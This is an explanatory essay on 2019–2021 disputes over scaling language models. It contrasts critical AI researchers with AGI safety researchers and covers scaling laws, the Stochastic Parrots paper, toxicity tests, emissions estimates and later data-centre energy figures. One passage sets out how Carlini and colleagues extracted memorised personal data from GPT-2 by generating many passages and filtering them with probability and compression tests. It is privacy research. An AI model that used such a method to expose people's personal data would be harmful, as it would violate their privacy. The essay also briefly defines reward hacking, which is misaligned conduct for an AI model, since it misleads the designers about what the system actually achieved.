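# Who opposed scaling large language models, 2019–2021: critical AI researchers and AGI safety researchers

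## Language models and the two groups of researchers, 2019–2021

A language model is a computer system that learns from a large body of text to predict missing text or the text that comes next. It can write by making such predictions over and over. Between 2019 and 2021, technology companies built increasingly large language models, going from about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to more than a trillion.

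Two groups of researchers warned about AI between 2019 and 2021. Critical AI researchers study AI's current effects on people and on the distribution of power. AGI safety researchers worry mainly about future artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across most intellectual tasks. People still disagree about which group opposed the growth of language models, partly because "opposed" can mean several things.

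### What a language model is and what scaling does

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, credit the idea of a language model to Claude Shannon in 1949. From the early 1980s, engineers built language models into speech recognisers and translation programs, typically to help pick the most likely sentence from several candidates. A language model predicts tokens, which may be characters, words or other strings. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the tokens that occur in the text. Some models predict a token from the context on both sides of it, while others use only the context before it, which makes them well suited to generating text.

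For a long time, making language models larger did not help much. Bender and colleagues observe that adding parameters to the LSTM, an older type of network, brought no noticeable gain. But the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, kept improving as engineers gave it more parameters and text. From 2018 on, the main way to get better results was scaling, which means increasing a model's parameters, training data and computation.

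The figures for BERT, GPT-3 and Switch-C in the table below come from Bender and colleagues' overview of large models. That overview doesn't include GPT-2, so the GPT-2 figures come from *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the announcement by its developer, OpenAI.

| Model | Developer | Year | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Google | 2019 | 340 million | 16 GB |
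| GPT-2 | OpenAI | 2019 | 1.5 billion | 40 GB |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 175 billion | 570 GB |
| Switch-C | Google | 2021 | 1.57 trillion | 745 GB |

Switch-C has about 4,600 times as many parameters as BERT. That ratio somewhat overstates the difference, because Switch-C uses only a small part of its network for each token, while BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 use all of theirs. The increase from GPT-2 to GPT-3, a factor of about 117, is a better comparison.

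GPT-2 made the case for scaling hard to ignore. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, then found that it could translate, summarise and answer questions to some degree without training for those tasks. It scored far below the best specialised systems on these tasks, but OpenAI guessed that more computation and data would raise its scores.

A year later there was a formula. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained a long series of models at OpenAI, from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and measured how each one's prediction error depended on its size, its data and the computation spent on it. Their measure of error, the loss, works as follows: for each token in a test text, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm of that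 probability, and average over the text. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. When neither data nor training time holds the model back, they found

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}, \qquad N_c \approx 8.8 \times 10^{13}$$

where *L* is the loss and *N* the number of parameters (leaving out those that merely encode the vocabulary and the positions of tokens). Regularities of this kind go by the name of scaling laws.

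For a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the largest size they tested, the formula gives a loss of about 2.30, and for a model ten times larger it gives about 1.93. The ratio between the two is 10 to the power −0.076, or 0.84, so the larger model's loss is 16% lower. The smaller model typically assigns a probability of about 10% to the right next token, and the larger one about 14.5%. Because the constant *N*<sub>c</sub> cancels out of the ratio, every tenfold increase in size lowers the loss by the same 16%. Going from GPT-2's size to GPT-3's should cut the loss by about 30%, although GPT-3 is about a hundred times larger than the largest model used to fit the formula.

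Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend flattening at the upper end, though they noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero. To a well-funded laboratory, this looked like a predictable return on investment. But each further 16% reduction in loss requires a model with ten times as many parameters, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same exponents as diminishing returns.

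What turned the finding into a recipe for very large models was a second result, about how to spend a budget. With ten times the computation, Kaplan and colleagues calculated, a laboratory should make its model about 5.4 times larger and increase the data only about 1.9 times. (Researchers at DeepMind revised the split in 2022, in favour of more data.)

Nobody had a settled explanation for the pattern, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still lists the reason for it as unclear. The formula also predicts only loss. It doesn't predict which tasks a larger model will manage or what harm it will do, which were the subjects of the later dispute.

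### The two groups

Critical AI researchers come from many disciplines. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who co-founded Black in AI, an organisation for Black researchers in the field. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the group's ideas to critical theory, applied ethics, and science and technology studies, the social study of how research and engineering get done. In 2019–2021 its members worked at universities, non-profits and the ethics teams of technology companies. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led one of those teams at Google.

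Their main venue was FAccT, the annual conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, where Bender and colleagues presented the Stochastic Parrots paper. Their funding came from universities, charitable foundations and, for those in corporate teams, the companies whose products they examined. Gebru set up an independent institute in December 2021 with support from funders including the Ford and MacArthur foundations.

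Critical researchers typically asked whose writing a new language model was trained on, who bore the burden of building it, and who would be hurt when it repeated what was in that writing. The answers tend to depend on institutions as much as on code, and so do the remedies, which include documenting data, involving the people affected, and regulation.

AGI safety research began with philosophers and self-taught theorists, among whom Roytburg and Miller name Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Both argued that an AI more intelligent than humans could pose an existential risk, meaning that it could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically damage humanity's prospects. In 2016, machine-learning researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which presented parts of this concern as engineering problems. Its five problems include reward hacking, where a system scores well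 without doing what its designers wanted, and scalable oversight, or supervising a system whose work people cannot easily check. This agenda is part of alignment, the field's term for making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend.

AGI safety researchers typically worked at small institutes such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, at university centres, or on the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. Much of their discussion took place on the Alignment Forum, a website that opened in 2018. Its founders judged that an online forum would allow faster and broader review than a conference or journal. So an AGI safety researcher's objection from 2020 may be in a comment thread, while a critical researcher's is probably in conference proceedings.

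Funding for AGI safety research was more concentrated. Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, was the largest donor, and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn was another important donor. The sums were modest by the companies' standards. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, spent about $7.5 million in 2020. The laboratories' safety teams relied on corporate money, from Google at DeepMind and increasingly from Microsoft at OpenAI.

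Many of these people also belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study of the community, opens with the imagined but realistic career of a student who reads Bostrom, joins online forums, decides to work on the risks of AI, and then takes a job at a company building large language models, reading safety papers from the forums in spare time. Under the community's norms, taking such a job was not a defection. Dario Amodei, first author of *Concrete Problems*, helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, and Kaplan and colleagues credit Amodei with guidance throughout their project. Any definition of "AGI safety researcher" that excludes people who scaled language models would leave out some of the field's central figures.

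Both groups worry about AI, and both included company employees. Roytburg and Miller describe the difference between them as control versus justice. AGI safety researchers ask whether people can keep a powerful system in check, while critical researchers ask whose interests it serves. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) attributes the difference mainly to a factual disagreement. AGI safety researchers generally think that continued progress will eventually make uncontrollable autonomous systems possible, while critical researchers think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible. The second account seems more useful because it explains why the same news about a larger model could alarm both groups for unrelated reasons.

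### People the labels do not fit

Many people do not fit neatly into either group. The mathematician Olle Häggström has tried to work in both AI ethics and AI safety, though he writes in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) that his original contributions are mostly in AI safety. Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge, wrote about both existential risk and present-day AI ethics. In 2020 she and Carina Prunkl proposed describing research along several separate dimensions, including how certain and how large a harm is, instead of dividing it into near-term and long-term work.

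Other critics of scaling belonged to neither group. Within mainstream language research, Emma Strubell and Roy Schwartz, each with colleagues, objected to the rising cost and energy use of large models. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, doubted that scale alone would bring real scientific advances. Some of these critics were sceptical of scaling earlier than most.

Later authors have gone further and criticized the two-camp picture itself. In *Views on AI Aren't Binary* (2024), Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas call it inaccurate in many ways because opinions about AI vary along more than one dimension. People disagree about whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether intelligence can be measured, and whether talk of extinction helps AI companies, and their answer to one of these questions doesn't reliably predict their answers to the others.

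The usual names cause trouble as well:

- "Near-term" suggests short-sightedness, and discrimination by machines is not about to go away.
- "Long-term" has aged badly. Häggström points out that many experts now expect the decisive advances within years, where in 2020 they spoke of decades.
- "Ethics" is an odd name for only one side when several of the best-known moral philosophers working on AI are on the other, as *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* notes.
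- "Safety", used only for extinction, implies that a biased system is no safety matter for the people it harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find a related tension: the obvious definition of the field, work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, does not match how its own researchers and organisations talk about it.

Some numerical evidence supports the critics. Among authors with at least two relevant papers at twelve major conferences from 2020 to 2025, Roytburg and Miller class 51% as mixed, even though most collaborations in their data stay on one side. But they sorted papers by keywords, and a single match from the other side's list is enough to class an author as mixed rather than pure. Their data also excludes preprints and forum posts, which make up much of what AGI safety researchers wrote.

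It would also be a mistake to read the hostility of 2023 back into 2019. The quarrel between the two groups became a public fight in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Critical researchers attacked the letter for neglecting harms that the industry was already causing. In November 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose story Häggström retells, admitted that only months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant nearly the same thing. The labels can still describe a researcher's main concern, but they do not show what that researcher thought about building larger models.

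### Ellen's claim

That inference matters to a claim by Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of AI Safety Camp, which helps newcomers start AI safety research. In September 2025 Ellen published a long criticism of the researchers who built GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI and then left to start the AI company Anthropic. Ellen argued that GPT-3 got the attention of researchers at rival companies. According to Ellen, some people were alarmed and argued internally against scaling, but they were "not AGI safety researchers, but critical AI researchers", with Gebru as the example.

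Ellen warns that the post is not a balanced analysis and skips many nuances. It focuses on eight people who went on to found, lead or advise Anthropic. Ellen has worked in AI safety for years, which makes the criticism harder to dismiss as one group attacking the other.

Ellen's claim can be read narrowly or broadly. On the narrow reading, it concerns people who resisted scaling within the companies that did it, so an essay on a public forum by someone employed elsewhere would not count against it. On the broad reading, AGI safety researchers as a group raised no alarm about scaling in these years, and a few clear objections, wherever they were posted, would be enough to refute it. The broad reading is more interesting but easier to refute. Both readings depend on what counts as arguing against scaling.

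### Four things "opposing scaling" can mean

A person can object to training larger models because they see building the system as itself the problem, even if no one outside the laboratory ever uses it. The 2023 pause letter, which called on laboratories to stop training above a certain level, is a clear example.

A person can object to spreading results and methods through publication. Someone might accept that a laboratory runs the experiments behind the scaling laws but still think it reckless to publish the formula where every competitor can read it. One of Ellen's complaints about the OpenAI group is of this kind.

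Releasing a model, which means letting others use or copy it, is separate from training it. OpenAI trained GPT-2 and published a technical paper about it, but held back the full version for fear of misuse. Smaller versions came out first, in what became a staged release. Delaying the full release was not an objection to scaling in the sense of training, and the same announcement invited readers who were excited about cutting-edge language models to apply for jobs.

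Finally, one can object that larger models receive too much money, talent and prestige at the expense of other research. This objection best describes the Stochastic Parrots paper. Bender and colleagues grant that studying how language models change with size is scientifically interesting, and they hope for "a reallocation of efforts" towards other approaches. They ask developers to weigh the drawbacks before building a model, which could well lead to some models never being built, but they do not call for a ban on training.

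A person or organization can hold almost any combination of these positions. For example, a laboratory can train models as fast as possible but release them slowly, and a professor can be relaxed about any single model but dismayed that a whole discipline is chasing the next one. This makes Ellen's claim hard to judge, because the answer depends on what counts as opposition. If only a demand to stop training counts, even the most famous critical paper of the period qualifies only in part. Counting doubts about release would make OpenAI an opponent of scaling in February 2019, when it was scaling up its own models.

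### Timeline, February 2019 to December 2021

- **14 February 2019:** OpenAI announces GPT-2 and releases only a much smaller version.
- **May 2019:** OpenAI releases a GPT-2 version with 345 million parameters and describes its policy as staged release.
- **July 2019:** Microsoft announces a $1 billion investment in OpenAI.
- **November 2019:** OpenAI releases the full GPT-2.
- **January 2020:** Kaplan and colleagues publish the scaling laws.
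- **May 2020:** OpenAI publishes its paper on GPT-3.
- **June 2020:** OpenAI opens a commercial service that gives outside developers access to GPT-3.
- **December 2020:** Gebru's employment at Google ends in a dispute over the Stochastic Parrots paper.
- **January 2021:** Google researchers publish Switch-C.
- **February 2021:** Google dismisses Mitchell.
- **3–10 March 2021:** FAccT takes place online, with the Stochastic Parrots paper on its programme.
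- **May 2021:** Former OpenAI researchers publicly launch Anthropic.
- **2 December 2021:** Gebru launches the Distributed AI Research Institute.
- **8 December 2021:** DeepMind presents Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters.

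## The critical researchers' case against ever larger models

The Stochastic Parrots paper of March 2021 is the best-known statement of the critical researchers' case, but the argument about cost goes back to two papers from the summer of 2019.

### The cost of training in 2019

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, estimated how much energy went into several well-known language-processing models. They did not repeat the full training runs. They ran each model for up to a day, usually on a single GPU (a graphics processor, the kind of chip that does most of the arithmetic in training), and recorded how much power the machine drew. They then scaled that reading up to the hardware and training time that the model's developers had reported:

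$$E = \frac{1.58\,t\,(p_c + p_r + g\,p_g)}{1000}$$

*E* is the energy in kilowatt-hours, *t* is the training time in hours, *p<sub>c</sub>* and *p<sub>r</sub>* are the watts drawn by the main processors and the memory, *g* is the number of GPUs, and *p<sub>g</sub>* is the watts drawn by each GPU. The factor 1.58, the average for data centres in 2018, accounts for cooling and other overheads. Each kilowatt-hour counts as 0.954 pounds of carbon dioxide, the American average.

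Strubell and colleagues estimated that training the smaller version of BERT, which took about 79 hours on 64 GPUs, used 1,507 kilowatt-hours and emitted about 650 kilograms of carbon dioxide. They compared these emissions to those of a flight across the United States. Renting the machines would have cost between $3,751 and $12,571.

Those amounts are modest. Newspapers reported a figure of 284 tonnes, roughly five times what an average car emits over its lifetime, fuel included. The figure is for a neural architecture search, in which a program tries many variants of a network to find a better design. Google researchers had run the search to improve machine translation. It used at least $150,000 of computing and raised the English-to-German score by 0.1 points of BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. The translation network was much smaller than GPT-2, though people came to associate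 the 284 tonnes with giant language models.

Their case study of their own work is less famous and probably more telling, because it shows how little of a project's expense comes from the final training run. They went through the logs of a sentence-analysis model they had built in 2018. A single training run cost $52 to $175 in rented computing. But over 172 days they had launched 4,789 runs, some of which crashed within minutes, and kept about 60 GPUs running around the clock. At cloud prices, the whole project comes to between $103,000 and $350,000, about 2,000 times the cost of one run.

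Strubell and colleagues worried at least as much about access as about the climate. They warned that university researchers with good ideas but no large computing budget would have to work on something else, and that funding would go to groups that already had it. They proposed a government-funded computing centre for academics. They calculated that buying the hardware for their own project would have cost about $145,000, half the price of renting it on demand, and other projects could have used it afterwards.

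A month later Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, looked at what the field rewarded. They sampled 60 papers from three leading conferences and noted what each claimed as its main contribution. Better accuracy was the aim of 90% of the papers from ACL, the main conference on language processing, 80% of those from NeurIPS (machine learning) and 75% of those from CVPR (computer vision). Schwartz and colleagues called the practice of buying better results with enormous amounts of computation "Red AI", and gave a rough formula for its cost:

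$$\text{Cost}(R) \propto E \cdot D \cdot H$$

The computation needed to produce a result grows with the computation needed to process one example, the number of training examples and the number of experiments needed to tune the system. A team that doubles all three needs eight times as much computation, while the benefit grows far more slowly.

Green AI, by contrast, means research that gets new results without more computation, and ideally with less. *Green AI* (2025), a systematic review of later work, found that researchers still widely cite this as the standard definition. Schwartz and colleagues wanted every paper to report the number of arithmetic operations behind its result, because that number doesn't depend on the chip or the local power grid. They thought Red AI was valuable but too dominant, and did not want it to stop. They also wanted a student with a laptop to have a chance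 of publishing at a top conference.

### Who pays

Bender and colleagues rest their own argument about cost on these two papers and add little measurement. One of their citations doesn't quite match its source: they write that none of the sampled papers had efficiency as a main contribution, while Schwartz and colleagues found that 10% of the ACL papers and 20% of the CVPR papers argued for a new efficiency result. (Perhaps those papers claimed better accuracy too.)

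They also ask who bears the environmental harm. Climate change reaches poor and marginalised communities first, while the benefits of large English models go mostly to people who are already well off, such as those who can buy a voice assistant and speak a language variety it handles. They question whether it is fair for people in the Maldives, or the 800,000 people affected by floods in Sudan, to suffer the environmental effects of English models when nobody builds comparable ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

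The unfairness is only as great as the emissions, so the later dispute about the numbers mattered. The critics also noted briefly that running a finished model might eventually use far more energy than training it, a point that has held up better than most of the figures.

### Why more text is not more diverse text

Bender and colleagues argue that even a dataset drawn from the whole web doesn't broadly represent everyone's views, because people drop out at every step between having something to say and having their words included in a training set.

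Text from the internet overrepresents young people and people in rich countries, because they are online more than others. The choice of sites can skew the data further. GPT-2 was trained on pages that users of the forum site Reddit had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. In surveys of Wikipedia editors, only 8.8% to 15% were women or girls. Harassment also drives people off some sites. In documented cases, Twitter suspended people who had received death threats but not the accounts that sent them.

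Finally, the data is filtered. To build GPT-3's training set, OpenAI trained a classifier to pick out web pages that resembled Wikipedia, books and the pages Reddit users had linked to. The web text used to train Switch-C excludes any page containing one of about 400 "bad" words. Most of these words have to do with sex, but some, such as "twink", are ordinary vocabulary on sites that LGBTQ people built for themselves, so the filter removes some of those sites along with pornography.

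The point about the word list is hard to dispute, although nobody had measured how much the list removed. The Reddit figures are weaker evidence, because they describe the people who shared and voted on links, most of whom didn't write the linked pages. Bender and colleagues also state that white supremacist and misogynistic views are more common in such data than in the population, but give no count of either.

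A related worry is "value lock". Social movements change how people talk about events, but a model trained before such a change keeps the older framing, and so does any product that relies on it. As Black Lives Matter grew, for example, Wikipedia editors wrote more, and faster, about police shootings of Black people and revised articles on earlier ones. Bender and colleagues doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain their biggest models often enough to keep up. They thought lighter retraining on carefully selected text might help, but movements that the press ignores would still be missing from the text.

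These problems would be easier to fix if developers knew what was in their data. Bender and colleagues introduced the term *documentation debt* for the situation where a dataset is undocumented and too big to document retroactively. Without documentation, nobody can trace a bad result to its source or hold anyone responsible for it. They recommend budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting only as much text as that budget covers. This argument bears more directly on size than their others because it implies a limit on how large a dataset should be.

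### Toxic output

Bender and colleagues relied largely on *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) for evidence of what a model does with the worst of its training text. Gehman's team took 100,000 sentences from a large collection of web text, cut each one in half and had five language models continue the first halves. Because toxic sentences are rare online, they drew equal numbers from four bands of toxicity. They scored everything with Perspective, a widely used automatic detector of rude and abusive comments.

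Each model generated 25 short continuations of every prompt. The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one continuation was more likely than not to be toxic.

| Model | Parameters | After a toxic prompt | After a non-toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 117 million | 90% | 60% |
| GPT-2 (smallest version) | 124 million | 88% | 48% |
| CTRL | 1.63 billion | 85% | 50% |
| CTRL, set to Wikipedia style | 1.63 billion | 82% | 44% |
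| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 87% | 50% |

The risk of any single continuation being bad is much lower than "half of all innocent prompts" suggests, because a prompt counts if even one of its 25 continuations is bad. If every prompt were equally risky, the rate would be a little under 3% per continuation, which is still high for a product that answers millions of people.

Gehman and colleagues then examined GPT-2's training text. About 4.3% of the documents were toxic by the same measure, even though OpenAI had excluded a list of offensive Reddit communities. At least 272,000 documents came from news sites with low or mixed reliability, and at least 63,000 had circulated in communities that Reddit had banned or restricted. Both counts are minimums because of documentation debt. OpenAI's dataset did not record the web addresses of its pages, so the team could trace only the roughly 29% of documents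 that also appeared in a public imitation of the dataset.

Attempts to fix the problem partly worked. Further training on non-toxic text cut the smallest GPT-2's toxicity rate after innocent prompts from 48% to 23%. A method that steers each word as the model writes cut it to 17%, but took 14 seconds per continuation instead of 0.2. Banning a list of swearwords only cut it to 43%.

The detector is not very reliable. When the researchers judged 100 of GPT-2's outputs, they agreed with one another only 80% of the time, and their judgements correlated only moderately with Perspective's scores. Such detectors also tend to overrate the toxicity of text that merely mentions a minority or uses African American English. Bender and colleagues drew the wider lesson that auditors can only test for prejudices they already know to look for.

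### Fluent text that nobody answers for

The name *stochastic parrot* comes from their claim that a language model strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Much of their account of harm would hold even if that claim were wrong, because it concerns how people read. People who read a fluent sentence automatically imagine someone who meant it and could answer for it if it were false, but there may be no such person behind a model's output.

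In 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software had turned his "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. Fluent translations lack the clumsy wording that would alert readers to a possible error. The case predates the models in dispute and involved a two-word post, so it shows the harm fluent errors can do but not how model size affects them. Bender and colleagues expected errors to be harder to notice in the output of larger models, because it stays coherent over whole paragraphs.

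Text can also express prejudice without slurs. Calling a woman's complaint of sexism a "tantrum" dismisses it, and a model trained on enough such writing will reproduce the pattern. Its output insults readers who belong to the group described and may reinforce the stereotype for other readers. The text also ends up on the web, where developers collect it to train the next model. When a model sorts job applications or search results, the people affected may never learn that it played a part.

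Bender and colleagues also worried about deliberate misuse. Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse, who study extremism, had shown that GPT-3 could write convincingly in the persona of a conspiracy theorist, usually on the first or second try. Bender and colleagues argued that an extremist group could fill a message board with such posts and make a potential recruit feel surrounded by like-minded people. They gave no example of a group that had done this.

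### Personal data

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) provided the evidence on privacy in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. The team included researchers from Google and OpenAI, among them Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper. At the time, most experts assumed that a model trained on so much text, and on each passage only a few times, would memorise almost none of it.

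The attack needs no access to the model's inner workings. The researchers generated a very large number of passages with GPT-2 and then searched for ones to which it assigned a suspiciously high probability. One test used an ordinary file-compression program. If a passage has irregular detail that the program cannot compress, but GPT-2 still assigns it a high probability, the passage was probably in GPT-2's training data.

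The researchers combined three ways of generating text with six such tests and picked 100 passages for each combination, or 1,800 in all. OpenAI found 604 of these word for word in the training data. The best combination produced 67 matches out of 100. Most of the 604 were harmless, such as headlines, software licences and error logs. But 46 contained the names of people who were not in the news, and 32 contained contact details, half of them belonging to private individuals. The usernames from one online chat had appeared in only one training document.

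Carlini and colleagues also tested the effect of model size. One document in the training data listed certain Reddit links repeatedly, some of them hundreds of times. They gave three versions of GPT-2 the part that all these links had in common and had each version complete the link 10,000 times. The version with 1.5 billion parameters reproduced every link that occurred 33 times or more. The version with 345 million reproduced about half of those, and the smallest reproduced none.

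It is unclear how much GPT-2 memorised in total. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), a follow-up, reports that the 2020 attack verifiably recovered about 0.00001% of the training data. Carlini and colleagues believed that their simple prompts had missed most of the memorised text. Bender and colleagues argue that collecting scattered personal details and offering a new way to find them is a harm in itself, even though GPT-2 learned from public web pages. Some of the memorised text had also since disappeared from its original pages.

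### How far the paper opposed scaling

The paper seems inconsistent about whether work on ever larger models should continue. Bender and colleagues ask what marginalised people would lose if the field "backs off from the path of ever larger LMs", and say that they advocate backing off. But near the end, they call on researchers to weigh the risks "while pursuing this research direction", which assumes that the work will continue.

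The sentences are compatible if the first is about the field, whose efforts the researchers hoped to redirect, and the second is about anyone who builds a large model anyway. The subtitle is "Can Language Models Be Too Big?", but the paper never gives a size that would be too big. The closest it comes to a limit is the rule about documentation, which, if followed strictly, would probably have ruled out GPT-3's 570 gigabytes of text.

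"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" uses its strictest language about work on synthetic human behaviour, rather than about model size. It calls this work "a bright line in ethical AI development" and argues that developers should understand its effects on society well enough to prevent foreseeable harm.

Their practical recommendations were as follows:

- Work out the financial and environmental cost of a model before deciding to build it, and count energy efficiency when judging the result.
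- Choose training text deliberately instead of taking whatever is easy to scrape, and record why each part is there.
- Hold a "pre-mortem", in which the team imagines that the project has failed and works backwards to the causes.
- Identify everyone the system will affect, including people who will never use it, and find out what they value while the design can still change.
- Put more effort into understanding how models get their scores, and less into raising them.
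- Where a large model does help people who need it, treat it as a technology with both good and bad uses. Their example is speech recognition, which produces captions for deaf people. They suggested watermarks that would make generated text detectable, and asked whether regulation could help.

Nearly all of this would be sound advice to someone building a small model.

### Goldberg's objection: the harms are not about size

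Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist at Bar-Ilan University, had made much the same observation before the conference. Goldberg (2021), in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, endorses most of the paper's content and urges people to read it, but objects that it frames the problem as one of size. A small model can also be racist, learn from terrible data and be just as hard to interpret. A model with more parameters can even use less energy than a smaller one, as Switch-C does. He thought the paper's framing would lead people to conclude that small models are safe.

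The evidence on toxic output supports him. GPT-3 has more than a thousand times as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2, but the two behaved almost identically in Gehman and colleagues' tests. Both were trained on similar text, which seems to have mattered far more than size.

But Goldberg also wrote that none of the paper's concerns is about model size, which is an overstatement. Bender and colleagues cite Carlini and colleagues' finding that larger models memorise more. Gebru answered him on social media that she and her co-authors counted the amount of data as part of a model's size. Goldberg replied that they had shown only that a large dataset is not automatically a good one, and had given no reason why a dataset could be too large. Documentation debt is such a reason, because a dataset is too large when its makers can no longer find out what is in it.

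One can in principle vary parameters, data and computation separately, but the laboratories were raising all three because, according to the scaling laws, this was how to get better models. In practice, building ever larger models therefore meant collecting more text and using more electricity, a point neither side emphasized much.

Goldberg's second objection was political. He read the paper as holding that a model should reflect the world as its authors would like it to be, when there are good reasons to model language as people actually use it. A filter for abusive messages has to recognise slurs. A historian may want a model that preserves the prejudices of a period, and novelists use offensive language on purpose. He thought the views behind the paper were North American and left-leaning. He said he shared many of them, but that the paper should have presented them as opinions.

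Several readers replied below Goldberg's critique. One pointed out that the passages he objected to describe what may follow if someone publishes a model's output, and don't prescribe what a model may contain. Goldberg conceded that this reading was possible and would remove most of the disagreement. The same reader also questioned whether scraped web text represents how people use language, which is a better reply because Goldberg's alternative depends on it doing so. Another reader asked why nobody demands that papers that assume bigger is better declare this as an opinion.

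### Google's recalculation

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues replied to the criticism about emissions in April 2021 with *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*. They had data that outsiders lacked, since seven of the nine authors worked at Google. One of the seven was Jeff Dean, who led AI research there when Gebru's employment ended.

They found that the architecture search behind the 284-tonne estimate had emitted 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less. Part of the gap came from Google's efficient chips and data centres. More of it arose because Strubell and colleagues had assumed that Google tested every candidate design at full size, when the Google team had used a small stand-in task and scaled up only the winners. Even for an organisation with average equipment, the old estimate was 18.7 times too high. Newspapers had also treated the search's emissions as those of training a single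 model, although a search of this kind happens once and anyone can then reuse the design.

That disposes of the number, but the same paper contains others.

| System | Parameters | Energy (MWh) | Net emissions (tonnes of CO₂ equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture search | 64 million per model | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| GShard | 619 billion | 24 | 4.3 |
| T5 | 11 billion | 86 | 47 |
| Switch Transformer | 1.5 trillion | 179 | 59 |
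| Meena | 2.6 billion | 232 | 96 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 1,287 | 552 |

The famous figure of 284 tonnes was badly wrong for the architecture search it described, but training GPT-3, the most prominent large language model of the day, emitted nearly twice that amount.

The table also supports Goldberg's point about parameters. Switch Transformer has more than eight times as many parameters as GPT-3 but took a seventh of the energy to train, because it uses only a small part of its network at a time.

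Patterson and colleagues considered the totals unremarkable. GPT-3's training emitted about as much as three round trips of a passenger jet between San Francisco and New York, and training the four large Google models they studied took less than 0.005% of the electricity Google used in 2019. They noted that the "long-feared explosion" in data centres' energy use had not happened. Consumption had risen by only 6% since 2010, while computing capacity had grown by 550%. Their figures covered only training, although they cited estimates that running finished models takes 80% to 90% of machine-learning computation. The figures also left out the manufacture of the hardware.

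The two sides had similar views on remedies. Patterson and colleagues agreed that conferences should reward efficiency and that researchers should publish their energy use, and Strubell helped with their paper. Competent outsiders had been wrong by a factor of 88 because the information they needed was not public, which was itself an argument for publishing.

A year later, most of the same team published *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022). They calculated that four good practices could cut the energy used in training by a factor of up to 100 and the emissions by a factor of up to 1,000. They concluded that if the whole field adopted these practices, total emissions from training would fall.

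### Energy use in 2025 and 2026

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes the most complete figures. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, and consumption by AI-focused centres rose by 50%. Total electricity use grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The increase for all data centres that year, about 70 terawatt-hours, is some 55,000 times the energy used to train GPT-3. The IEA expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, around 3% of world electricity demand.

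The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. If simple AI queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 1% of what data centres consume today. Total energy use has still risen, because far more people use AI and because newer uses, such as video and agents working on long tasks, can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a short text answer. These trends count against both sides of the 2021 argument. Greater efficiency, the main remedy proposed in Green AI, did not reduce consumption, and the explosion in energy use that Patterson and colleagues thought had been avoided now seems to be under way.

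Harvard researchers estimated that 403 of the largest American data centres used 82 terawatt-hours of electricity between May 2024 and April 2025 and caused 25.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, two to three times what earlier studies had found, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Study estimates magnitude of data centre pollution* (2026). The researchers had to model much of this because companies disclose so little, and ITPro's *US hyperscale data centers use more energy than Denmark* gives their range as 68 to 99 terawatt-hours. They also couldn't separate AI from ordinary cloud computing, according to Tom's Guide's *U.S. data centers emit as much CO2 as all of Denmark*.

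The IEA's latest annual outlook projects that data centres' emissions will rise by 70% by 2030, as Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. By then, coal will supply about half the power for AI data centres in China, and gas about 60% in the United States, according to Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion*. *Estimating the growth in emissions from AI data centres* (Vanderbauwhede, 2026) finds that manufacturing the machines also accounts for a considerable part of the projected total.

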